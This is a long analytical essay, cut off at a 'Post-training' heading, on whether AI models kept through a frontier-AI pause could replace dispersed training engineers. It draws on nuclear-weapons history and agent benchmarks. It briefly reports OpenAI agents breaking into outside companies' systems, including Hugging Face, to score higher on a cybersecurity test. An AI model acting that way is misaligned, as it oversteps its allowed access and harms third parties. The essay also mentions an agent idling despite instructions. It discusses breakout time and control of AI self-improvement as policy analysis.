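# Existing AI models as a store of training expertise during a pause

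## The argument that models can keep the expertise a pause would disperse

A pause on frontier AI would be an agreed halt to, or cap on, training models above a set level of computing power or capability. Frontier models are the most capable of their day, and only a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, know how to make them. During a pause of several years, their engineers would take other jobs and fall out of practice. Anyone who wanted to start again, lawfully or in secret, would first have to recover the skill, which some supporters of a pause see as one of its benefits.

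According to the repository argument, losing engineers during a pause would matter little because existing models are a store of expertise. The models that companies trained before the pause would still exist. They can write code, find bugs and explain how training works, so they could supply much of what the missing engineers used to. If the argument is right, a pause gives less protection against cheating than its supporters hope, and a lawful restart would be quicker.

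### How companies make a frontier model

To build a new model, engineers first gather text and computer code, much of it from the web. They remove duplicates and junk and decide how much of each kind of data to use. Software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Pre-training comes next and usually takes the largest share of the computing power. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. At each point in the text, the model assigns some probability *p* to the token that follows, and the training program adjusts the weights to lower −ln *p*, averaged over the data. A probability of 50% gives a value of 0.69, and a probability of 1% gives 4.6. Training takes about six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per weight per token if the model uses all its weights for every token. With 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens,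 the total is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about 17 days without interruptions.

Something usually does break. The chips in a cluster work on one model in step with each other, so a bad chip, cable or software update can stop all of them, and operators spend much of a run watching for faults. Their insurance is the checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. If the software saves one every half hour, a crash costs at most half an hour of computing plus the time to find the fault and restart. (To resume exactly where they left off, the operators also need some bookkeeping numbers that the training program keeps for each weight.)

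A pre-trained model can continue any text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, engineers train it further on worked examples, on human judgments of which of two answers is better, and on tasks that software can grade, such as programming problems with tests. Post-training gives a model much of the skill it needs to work as an agent, which means using tools in a loop, writing and running code over many steps.

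Training a model produces a file. The programmer Simon Willison, in a talk excerpted in earthli's *Simon Willison on LLMs*, described one small model, Vicuna 7B, as nothing but 4.2 gigabytes of numbers on his computer. Frontier models are much bigger, but even a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

The training pipeline consists of the data preparation, the code, the cluster software and the procedures for using them together. In *When AI builds itself*, published on June 4, 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark divide the work into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments, reading the results, picking what to try next). A successor to a dispersed team would need both kinds of expertise.

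### What a pause would stop, and what could outlast it

Every version of a pause bars new training above the cap. Some would let people keep using existing models, and others would have governments delete the strongest ones. Five things could last through the pause in some form: people, documents, code, chips and weights.

The people would mostly still be alive and employable, but out of practice and no longer a team. Documents would keep well. Code files would also stay intact, but training code depends on specific software versions and chips, which change or disappear. Chips wear out, and their owners would put them to other uses during the pause. Model weights can be copied exactly and do not decay.

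Explicit knowledge is what people can write down and pass on in documents or files, such as the design of a new kind of network. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody could, so people learn it by practice or from each other. An example is knowing from the look of an error curve whether to stop a run that has cost millions of dollars or leave it alone for another day. The worry about dispersal is mostly about tacit knowledge, and the repository argument depends largely on whether weights hold any of it.

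### The 2026 debate over pausing and slowing

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argued that the world would be better off with "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". This would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop on the same terms, each able to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic expected to slow or pause too if such a system existed. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026), others in the industry and White House officials had already accused the company of overstating the risks to hold back rivals.

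Then, in an accident at OpenAI, the company's agents broke into the systems of outside companies, including the model-hosting site Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, and later said the industry might have to "pace" development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

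In late July, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than a thousand people soon signed it, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The Decoder pointed out that the signatories were asking for working brakes and did not call for a stop. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes pacing to mean controlling when AIs above a given capability level get developed in a given jurisdiction. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi quotes a looser version from Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, in which pausing means stepping on the brakes and pacing means not strapping a rocket engine to the car.

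On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Mok (2026) starts his account of the month's argument with this resignation in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. Coxon had spent three years on pre-training research at the two companies, so he is an example of the people whose knowledge a pause would disperse. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay with a three-step plan: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination between governments worldwide. He proposes slowing down but rejects a halt: "Pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress." He also thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time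 were too weak for anyone to learn much about the risks from them.

Altman called the plan for outside evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk agreed that development should slow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that President Trump dismissed the campaign as a conspiracy that works in China's favor, Chinese state media described it as an American attempt at containment, and European governments ruled out halting AI. The obvious cause of the Chinese reaction was that Amodei had also asked Washington to stop selling powerful AI chips to China, a request that *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) presented alongside the commerce ministry's rebuke. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar,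 2026) found the US Congress divided and unlikely to legislate.

Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House on September 24 and agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) listed technology competition among the questions they left unresolved. There is a good deal of support inside the AI companies for being able to slow down, but the two governments have agreed to nothing close to a multi-year international halt, which is when lost expertise would matter most.

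### Breakout time

Know-how matters to a pause because it affects breakout time, which is how long a party that leaves or cheats would need to reach a forbidden capability. The term comes from arms control. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb so that other governments would have time to notice and respond.

One plan for an AI pause, written shortly before the September summit, borrows this design. It would set the cap so that a skilled team with ample resources would need an estimated two to three years to get from the permitted models to dangerous ones. "Dangerous" here means able to improve itself without human help or to carry out biological attacks. The margin is wide to allow for error. If an estimate of three years turns out to be one, governments can still react, whereas an estimate of one year might turn out to be four months.

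The plan also contains an early form of the repository argument. AI models speed up work on their successors, whereas having 25 pounds of enriched uranium does not speed up the enrichment of the next 25. Researchers already use models to fine-tune systems, improve training pipelines and try out new ideas. The author concludes that going from 80% to 100% of the way to danger will take less time than going from 60% to 80%, and leans toward destroying the weights of the strongest existing models, including GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Tighter chip limits can partly substitute for destroying weights. A pause that keeps GPT-6 and allows each party *N* chips might give about the same breakout time as one that keeps only the weaker Fable 5.0 and allows 2*N*.

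The plan's estimate of breakout time assumes that a skilled team is available. If the skilled teams have scattered, the real breakout time is longer, which provides a safety margin that nobody had to negotiate. If the repository argument is right, this margin is small.

As a rough sum, for a group that does one thing after another:

breakout time = time to get chips + time to rebuild the pipeline + time to train

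Without the lost know-how, a group takes longer to rebuild its training pipeline and has more failed training runs. But it can often rebuild the pipeline while it is still collecting chips. In that case, slower rebuilding delays the group only if it takes longer than collecting the chips.

### The premises and who holds them

Set out in steps, the repository argument runs like this:

1. Capable models survive the pause.
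2. Those models hold the knowledge that training a frontier model requires.
3. They can turn that knowledge into a working pipeline.
4. Someone has the chips to run them, and access to them.
5. So losing the people adds little delay.

Different people hold different parts of this, and holding one part commits nobody to the rest.

The easiest part of the argument to defend is that some models would survive a pause. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, because anyone may download the weights. The breakout-time plan accepts that destroying the weights of the frontier models would push everyone back only as far as the best open-weight ones, which it estimates are six to eight months behind. Whether any stronger models survive depends on the terms of the pause.

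The best-known image of a model as a store of knowledge comes from Willison, who keeps a few open-weight models on a USB stick in case civilization collapses. He told *MIT Technology Review* in July 2025 that it was like having a "weird, condensed, faulty version of Wikipedia" to help reboot society. He was partly joking, and called the scheme a "dystopian backup plan". Willison (2025) passed on a comparison by Evan Hahn in which the text of the English Wikipedia takes up 13.82 gigabytes and the model Mistral Small 3.2 takes up 15. Training compresses a vastly larger body of text into about the space of one encyclopedia, so the model tends to retain common facts well and rare ones badly. This fault counts against the premise that models can preserve training expertise, because much of what a lab knows about its own training runs is rare and unpublished.

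The main evidence that models can turn knowledge into a working pipeline comes from AI companies. Anthropic reported that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the cluster, and Claude found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. One employee had not personally written any code for about five months, so some of the hands-on skills that a pause is supposed to erode are already going unused. Lermen (2026) cites two forecasts of further automation. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicts a fully automated research system by 2028, and Clark put the chance of AI research and development with no humans involved by the end of 2028 at 60%. Lermen adds that statements from commercial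 labs need to be read in context, and Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* found critics who did not accept Anthropic's warning.

The Anthropic figures are strong evidence about what models do in a lab that has experienced staff to set the goals and a pipeline that already runs. A restart after a long pause would have neither. Anthropic also reports large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, and an inexperienced team would need the most help with choosing goals.

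Whether chips and access remain available depends on enforcement. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, and the breakout-time plan acknowledges that a large stock of AI chips already exists and is poorly monitored. Anthropic similarly notes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Access could still be the weak point. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whose comment Willison (2026) reposted in June, suggested that the lab with the top model should agree not to use it for frontier research while everyone else gets access. The frontier would then stand still by definition. Howard does not want AI slowed down at all and was making a point about consistency. But he assumes that who may use the best model for AI research determines how fast the frontier moves, and the fourth premise needs the same assumption.

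The opposing view appeared in public discussion of *AI 2040*, a scenario by Lifland and others about a negotiated slowdown. A commenter proposed that the United States, its allies and China destroy much of the existing stock of AI chips, the factories that make them and the machines inside those factories, and also disperse the teams at the hardware companies concerned "so institutional knowledge is lost". This treats expertise as something a treaty can remove by separating the people who have it. The idea is fairly plausible for hardware companies, since skill with lenses, lasers and chemical processes is probably far from anything in a model's training data. It would be harder to make the same measure work at AI labs. Their product is software, their engineers already hand much of the work to models, and dispersing them achieves little if premises two and three are true.

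A reply in the same discussion raised a different difficulty, that a secret project might keep 100,000 chips while everyone else dismantled theirs. Over a decade, the project might make its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient, and it would gain more from the secret than it could if others were still building. It would also have kept its engineers together and working, so only the complying parties' engineers would have dispersed.

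## Where nuclear weapons knowledge was kept

The idea that a society could lose a technology by losing the people who understand it is older than the debate about AI. In 1995 Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, argued that if governments stopped designing nuclear weapons for long enough, part of the ability to build them would disappear. MacKenzie reprinted their article almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines* (1996). The article is probably the fullest case for the assumption that dispersing experts removes expertise, and anyone who makes the repository argument has to explain why AI would be different.

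### The case that the bomb could be lost

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi disputed the usual view that the bomb cannot be uninvented. They accepted that the physics textbooks would survive anything short of a social catastrophe, but thought that designing and building a bomb also took tacit knowledge. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of their argument, compared this with riding a bicycle, which nobody teaches by giving a child a long list of instructions. Such skills fade without practice, and if the last experts train no successors, the skills are lost when they die. Later engineers would still have drawings and reports, but these would be incomplete as instructions, and working out the rest might be as hard as it was the first time. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that a gap of about two generations could be enough for this to happen.

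The Nagasaki bomb shows where instructions might fall short. It worked by squeezing a ball of plutonium until it was dense enough for a chain reaction. Blocks of explosive around the ball, called lenses, had to go off at almost the same instant so that the shock wave arrived evenly from every side, and a small initiator at the center had to release a burst of neutrons at the right moment. If the reaction starts too early, the bomb fizzles, blowing itself apart with a fraction of its possible force. Library books explain this much, but knowing it isn't enough to make explosive blocks without cracks or bubbles.

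The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American program, badly underestimated the engineering work. Robert Oppenheimer, who became director of its design laboratory at Los Alamos, wrote in 1942 that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory was for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later it had about 3,000 technical staff. Some were there because of a decision to purify plutonium on site, but many were working on engineering problems that had seemed trivial beforehand.

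MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, most of them at Los Alamos or at Livermore, the second American design laboratory. By the late 1980s these laboratories relied on large simulation programs, called codes, to calculate how a proposed weapon would explode. Each code had between 100,000 and a million lines. The designers trusted the basic physics but said that the codes left out major pieces of it. One estimated that the codes accounted for 95% of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only 50%. So designers adjusted each code against past nuclear tests and used no new code until it reproduced the old results. They considered a prediction pretty good if it came within 25% of the measured explosive yield, and sometimes nobody knew why a code gave the right yield.

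The interviewees filled the gap with what they called judgement, a feel for which parts of a code to believe and whether a change in temperature, age or manufacture would affect the weapon. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. The interviewees estimated that the United States had between fifty and seventy good designers in the late 1980s. One of them had tried to write down what he knew in a classified textbook but could not, because the subject was "too dynamic". Much of the judgement also belonged to the group. Younger designers took their code results to older ones whose designs had been tested, and colleagues reviewed every weapon at length before it went into production.

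Factory work also required judgement. For each type of weapon, Livermore's designers dealt with 150 to 200 queries a month about whether a nick or scratch on a part mattered. For one warhead, engineers tried several instruments for checking that a metal surface was clean enough to bond, but none worked as well as a person watching for the surface to turn shiny and then slightly hazy.

Having a detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb did not enable the Soviet Union to copy it quickly. The physicist and spy Klaus Fuchs had supplied the description, along with a diagram, and Stalin gave the work top priority. The work still took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. When Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 people, officials wondered why he needed so many, and he ended up needing many times that number.

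Britain was better placed, because more than twenty of its scientists, including Fuchs, had worked at Los Alamos. They wrote a manual from memory, hoping to skip the laborious parts. Copying the bomb still took five years. Planners in 1944 had expected fewer than 400 staff to cover both reactors and weapons, but by early 1952 the program had over 5,000, not counting industrial workers. The explosive lenses shrank unevenly in their molds, and nobody could prevent it, so the team filled the gaps with PVC tape. Pakistan reportedly received a design that China had already tested and then needed several years to master it.

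The comparison is complicated because these countries also had to produce their own plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas Livermore could draw on the American stock of bomb material when it opened in 1952. Its cleared staff could also read what Los Alamos had written. Livermore's first two tests fizzled, the first so badly that the tower holding the bomb was still standing afterwards. But Livermore had chosen to try a new material instead of copying Los Alamos, so the failures do not prove that good documents were useless.

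### How strong the case is

MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged weaknesses in their evidence. Some of the designers' testimony came from a long fight against a ban on nuclear testing, and people who want to keep testing have a reason to say that computers cannot replace it. But the minority of laboratory staff who favored a ban did not deny that judgement mattered, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend the codes. A more serious problem is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on compact, highly tuned weapons, in which small errors can ruin the result, while larger and cruder bombs tolerate more error.

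The historical evidence is also mixed. The overseas programs known in 1995 all seem to have succeeded with their first nuclear tests, which is evidence against the theory that the skill is local and hard to recreate. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs did so faster than it had. Some of what looked like tacit knowledge may also have been written knowledge from metallurgy or engineering that physicists lacked.

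An Iranian example shows how blurred the line between tacit and written knowledge can be. Many of Iran's uranium centrifuges were destroying themselves, and for some time its engineers could not see why. Technicians had assembled them with bare hands, and traces of sweat and skin were enough to unbalance rotors turning at least 60,000 times a minute. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) presents this as a case of missing tacit knowledge. The engineers did lack the knowledge, but an instruction to wear gloves is easy to write down once somebody has worked out that it is needed. A language model could pass on many tips like this if they were in the text it was trained on.

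Skills can also be built into equipment. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives the example of PCR, the standard method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, and now laboratories buy a machine. Iraq tried something similar with the bomb in the 1980s, buying vacuum furnaces, an explosives press, high-speed cameras and relevant software. MacKenzie and Spinardi report that when the 1991 Gulf War ended the effort, Iraq was still short of skilled people and had no final design and no bomb. Open-source training software is the nearest equivalent in AI. A student can start a small training run with a few lines that call code written by experts, but may not know what to do when the run goes wrong.

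The two sociologists' final claim is milder than the word "uninvented" suggests. Nobody would forget that bombs are possible, or that both uranium and plutonium work, and knowing this would save a great deal of effort. Civilian reactors and armor-piercing explosives would keep some of the skills in use. Building a crude bomb might take much less judgement than building a modern warhead. The sociologists compared the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down without preventing them. After a long enough gap, even a government with full records would need considerable effort to build a bomb again. If it also had to make the bomb material, inspectors might notice in time.

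Dennis, writing in a CIA journal, similarly concluded that a program without tacit knowledge will probably have more early failures, cost more and take longer, but will not stop. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats a weapons complex as a system of materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs, all of which a government could take apart. He accepts that a state determined to rearm at any cost could probably still do it.

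The nuclear record is therefore fairly good evidence that losing skills lengthens breakout time, but it provides very little evidence that the loss is permanent.

### When the tests stopped

The closest thing to an AI pause in the history of weapons laboratories is the end of nuclear testing. Governments stopped full-scale tests but left the staff, computers and documents in place. People who were there during a first, voluntary moratorium from 1958 to 1961 told MacKenzie and Spinardi that designers increasingly trusted their computer codes, especially once some of the senior staff had left. Then a new underground test showed that the designers had badly underestimated how the decay of tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the explosion, would affect aging weapons.

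The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons again in 1992 and has not resumed. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who went to Livermore in 1987 to study its scientists, describes the change in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?* In the 1980s the laboratory had insisted it could not vouch for aging weapons without tests. In May 1993 the energy secretary made the laboratory directors argue this against three physicists who wanted a test ban. On the second afternoon one director offered to keep the weapons reliable without testing if the laboratories kept the same resources. The replacement program cost $4.5 billion a year at first and more than $8 billion by 2015. It paid for giant lasers, X-ray machines and some of the world's fastest computers.

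The designers had called testing essential, but within a decade their institution was saying it was not. This reversal makes their earlier testimony seem a little less reliable. Miller, one of the Livermore designers the sociologists interviewed in 1990, writes in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* that the country has kept its confidence in the weapons since 1992 without any test that produced a nuclear yield.

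But the laboratories never dispersed. Gusterson found that young designers had also learned the trade and earned their rank through tests, and that the new experiments and simulations gave Livermore other ways to train and judge them. Even so, according to Physics Today's *Academies urge new weapons designs* (2015), the National Academies concluded that designers had been unable to exercise their full range of skills since 1992, and urged the two laboratories to compete at designing warheads and building prototypes. So expertise survived a ban on full-scale tests fairly well when a government spent billions of dollars a year on keeping the experts together and busy. Expertise would be much harder to preserve in an AI pause that sent the engineers to other jobs.

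Gusterson remained unsure how anyone could know that the weapons worked. A senior designer he talked to in 1995 compared novices who relied on a computer code to drunk drivers, who think their judgment is very good when it is not. The comparison also fits a new team restarting AI training with help from a retained model, because the team would get confident answers and have little experience to help them tell good ones from bad.

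### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The United States made it in the 1980s and then closed the plant. When the government wanted more to refurbish the warheads, it no longer knew how to make it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that the weapons agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left, according to Fox News' *Nuclear Warhead Upgrade Delayed Government Labs Forgot How to Make Parts*.

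After the agency rebuilt the process, it ran into a more unusual problem than careless record-keeping. The original material had owed some of its quality to an impurity that nobody had recognized as important. Newer cleaning methods were removing the substance that produced the impurity, according to Historic Mysteries, a popular website and not a strong source. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* also attributes the problem to the impurity, and refers to a 2009 article in Los Alamos's own weapons journal, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". Perfect records and all the old staff might not have helped, because the people who made the original did not know why it worked.

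The agency learned to make Fogbank again. In answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it said it had solved all the production problems and that the new Fogbank was as good as the old, if not better. Historic Mysteries adds that engineers could now control the quality more closely because they knew what the impurity did. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which opposes new warheads, complained that officials had used the lost material as an argument for designing replacements when they had only needed to put some effort into making it again.

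People could not have learned about the impurity from a retained model if no text mentioned it. But the model might have helped them look for it by suggesting what had changed between the old and new processes and which experiments would show whether the change mattered.

AI training probably has ingredients like this too. A run might depend on the order of the data, or on a default setting in a software library, without anyone having noticed. Software has an advantage over chemistry here, because an exact copy of the code and data preserves the ingredient even if nobody knows about it. But this helps only while the copy still runs. If engineers have to move old code to new chips and libraries after a pause, they could remove something important while tidying it up, much as the cleaning process did.

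### Three physicists and a library

The best evidence on the other side comes from Livermore. In the spring of 1964 the laboratory asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. It wanted to know whether another, unnamed country, the "Nth country", could do the same. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. According to the National Security Archive (2025), all three had doctorates and none had designed a weapon before. They could use the laboratory's computers, the open literature and unclassified technical help. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that facial expressions would not give them hints.

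The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment could have designed a uranium gun bomb, the simpler Hiroshima type, much sooner. They chose plutonium implosion instead, partly because it was the more interesting problem. Two reviewers remarked that a real government might care less about interesting problems and more about quick results. By December 1966, after about three person-years of work, the physicists had a final design. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, collected the findings in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967). He later told the physicists that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly the size of the Hiroshima explosion.

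The drawings were apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to work from, but nobody built the bomb. The experimenters never had to cast an explosive lens or handle molten plutonium, which is where the British and Soviet teams lost so much time. The report estimated that a reactor and plants to make the plutonium would cost $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run with a staff of several hundred. Frank did not think that just any three physicists would have managed, since these three were in the top quarter of American PhDs in the field. The designers thought a hydrogen bomb would not be credible without a test. Frank also told audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that real understanding was much harder to transfer.

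The experiment and the interviews can be reconciled because they concern different tasks. Dobson and Selden designed a large, basic bomb on paper, while the designers who talked about judgement were refining small warheads and were responsible for thousands of manufactured parts. Able people with a good library did not need the experience of Los Alamos to produce a basic design, although it helped them greatly to know that a bomb could be built.

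### How far the comparison with AI holds

The Nth Country Experiment is an encouraging precedent for the repository argument. A retained model has been trained on much of the open literature about AI, so it might produce a design for a new team, as Dobson and Selden did for their imaginary country. A good design would also bring an AI team closer to a finished product than it would a bomb team. Building a bomb from a design still requires furnaces, molds and machine tools, but the design of a training run is largely code, and running that code is most of the manufacturing. Clusters have physical faults, and making the chips takes as much craft as anything in a weapons plant, but a group that already has working chips avoids most of the steps that delayed the British.

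AI engineers also get much better feedback than bomb designers did. A nuclear explosion destroys the bomb and the nearby sensors, and designers could not put instruments inside the bomb without stopping it from working. They learned the total result and had to guess at the steps that led to it. AI engineers can record every step of a training run, save checkpoints along the way and cheaply repeat a small run with one setting changed. Someone who has lost the skill, or never had it, could relearn a good deal in weeks of small runs. But full-size runs are few and expensive, and a pause would forbid them, so engineers' judgement about problems that appear only at full size would suffer, much as bomb designers' judgement did without tests.

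The weapons laboratories kept nuclear knowledge in their simulation codes, the data from past tests and the weapons themselves, as well as in people and documents. A simulation code is in some ways a fair precedent for a retained model. It is a file that anyone with access can copy, and it contains some of the judgement of the people who wrote it, because they decided which approximations to make. But it only calculates what would happen to a design that somebody gives it, and an experienced person has to think of the design and decide whether to believe the answer. A retained model working as an agent can write, run and correct code itself. It is harder to say whether it also has any of the judgement that people never wrote down.

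After a halt in nuclear weapons development, engineers can still take a stored warhead apart and measure every piece, but they have to supply all the skill needed to design the next one. An AI model kept through a pause is also a finished sample of the product, but it could do some of the skilled work of making its successor.

The weapons laboratories have begun to close this gap. By 2021, Los Alamos was planning to use AI to catalog and search its classified collections (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2021). It now has Terrier, a chatbot on its classified network that lets researchers search more than two million documents, including production records from the closed plant that once made most of the country's plutonium cores. To build it, the team interviewed weapons experts to map how the important concepts were connected, then used language models to summarize documents and pick out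 keywords (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026). Managers had estimated that a person would need about 2,000 years to catalog the eight decades of paper. Terrier answers questions with results from the relevant documents and does not compose a general reply, so it is more a search tool than a source of design expertise. OpenAI models have also been running on Venado, one of the laboratory's supercomputers, since about 2025.

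If the United States stopped designing weapons now, later designers could ask the archive questions in ordinary English, which would remove some of the difficulty that MacKenzie and Spinardi described in 1995. The laboratory does not seem to think this is enough. The head of the division that looks after its weapons data writes in the same magazine about mentorship and passing on in person lessons that are not in any manual or database.

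## How well current models write and run training code

The repository argument holds only if retained models can write and run training code well enough to replace engineers who have left. Researchers test this ability by giving an agent a training job, a few chips and a deadline, then comparing the result with human engineers' work.

The broadest test so far, *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November 2026 and tested 11 agents on six jobs. Each agent was a model paired with a harness, which is the program that runs the model in a loop and carries out its commands. Three of the jobs were stages of training, and the others were serving a large model to users, writing a harness, and sharing a cluster among 28 models. A score of 1 on a job matches the result of a respected human-built system on the same chips. The agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged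 1.25, and the other ten averaged 0.60. None of the agents had internet access, so they had only the models' weights and the files on the machine.

### Preparing the data

Tests of agents tend to skip the early steps of data preparation. Singularity-Bench's pre-training job, for example, supplied text already split into tokens. The evidence on whether agents can choose between datasets is better.

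One of the six jobs was mid-training, a stage after pre-training in which engineers train a model on selected text to prepare it for post-training. The agents got 15 public datasets and a base model with about a billion weights. The datasets held far more text than the agents could use in the 12 hours allowed. Each resulting model then went through the same five hours of reinforcement learning, in which software rewards a model for solving problems correctly, and was tested on mathematics, programming and science. The agents did not know in advance which tests would be used.

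A model with no mid-training averaged 9.5%. Using the 15 datasets in equal shares gave 11.7%, a published human recipe gave 17.5%, and Opus 5.5 reached 31.9%. Opus trained the model almost entirely on worked solutions that finished in the formats graders accept. Learning to match those formats probably explains a good part of the gain, though it is a real skill. No model did better than guessing on the science test. Most of the other agents did badly. Five of the 11 scored below the equal-shares mixture, and four of those scored below the model with no mid-training.

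### Model code, optimizer and settings

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants use eight H100 chips to train a model with 124 million weights until its average error on held-out text falls to a set value. Between May 2024 and March 2026, they cut the time from 45 minutes to under 90 seconds.

In April 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, used Claude Code to help sort the 77 record-setting entries by where their ideas came from. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, ideas adapted from existing work made it another 3.0 times faster, and ideas invented for the contest another 1.6 times. These multiply to roughly the total speedup of 31 times. One of the inventions was Muon, an optimizer (a rule that turns the measured error into changes to the weights).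 Two large Chinese models, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, were later trained with it.

The official history lists four of the records as joint work by an AI agent and a human. Companies had built all four agents specifically for this kind of research. Locus and Aster improved low-level chip code, Hiverge worked mainly on how the job is divided among the chips, and Station changed the training schedule. Station also found that compiled code had silently ignored one of the settings, a bug that human contestants had missed for months. METR rated the four contributions as shallow or moderate but thought recent human entries were much the same. It is unclear how closely people steered these agents or how many attempts failed.

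*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, gives a fuller account of agents at work. For two weeks, the company let Codex (OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5) and Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) work on a version of the contest in which entrants try to reach the target error in as few training steps as possible and may change little besides the optimizer and its settings. The agents made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 chip-hours. Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the best human entry, which took 2,990.

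The agents were good at searching settings and combining published methods, but poor at inventing methods themselves. When the company required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the baseline. Claude's winning entry was built on Contra-Muon, an optimizer that a human contestant had posted publicly. Claude found it only because the agent stopped working, staff restarted it, and it then looked at the contest's latest submissions.

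The agents' experimental habits were also uneven. They would try a new optimizer without readjusting the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, and then drop an idea that might have worked. They kept adding components and rarely checked whether the old ones still helped. Staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to see what the agents were doing. In the first session, Claude treated the task as finished and was idle for about 22 hours, despite instructions to keep going.

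Agents did worse than this in 2025. The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark tested whether they could recover speedups that human contestants had already found. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best recovered only 46%, even with hints. PaperBench, also from 2025, had agents replicate published AI papers, which is closer to the work of a restart than inventing new methods. By spring 2026, agents were setting records in the speedrun itself. The comparison slightly favors the newer agents, because Prime Intellect's had two weeks, a lot of computing power and access to the latest human entries.

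### The pre-training run

In Singularity-Bench's pre-training job, each agent had 12 hours on four GB300 chips to train a language model from scratch. It had about eight million documents and nanoGPT, a compact public training program, and could choose the model's size and design, the optimizer and the numerical precision. The score was perplexity on private documents. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct next token, and training lowers that average. A perplexity of 14 means that predicting the next token is about as uncertain for the model as choosing among 14 equally likely ones.

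The human baseline, a published recipe for the open model OLMo 2, reached 14.17. Opus 5.5 beat it with 12.77, using half as much computation. Three other agents also beat the baseline, including one running the open-weight Kimi K3. Opus started its main run within 44 minutes. It measured the chips' speed before choosing the model's size, and it timed the learning rate to reach zero just before the deadline. The model fees were about $45, not counting the cost of the chips.

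The baseline may have been fairly easy to beat. Its learning rate fell to zero over the last 1.3% of the run, while Opus's did so over the last 40%, which suggests that nobody had retuned the baseline recipe for half a day of training. Even so, Opus worked alone and, in half a day, competently did what a new team would need to learn first.

The gap between the agents came mostly from how efficiently their code ran. Five got compiled code working on the GB300s and sustained 795 to 923 trillion operations a second per chip, compared with 307 to 513 trillion for five others that did not. None tried an unusual design. The remaining agent, running the open-weight MiniMax M3, had nothing to submit because it never saved a checkpoint. Running on four chips in one machine, the agents had little exposure to the hardware faults that interrupt runs on large clusters.

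### Post-training

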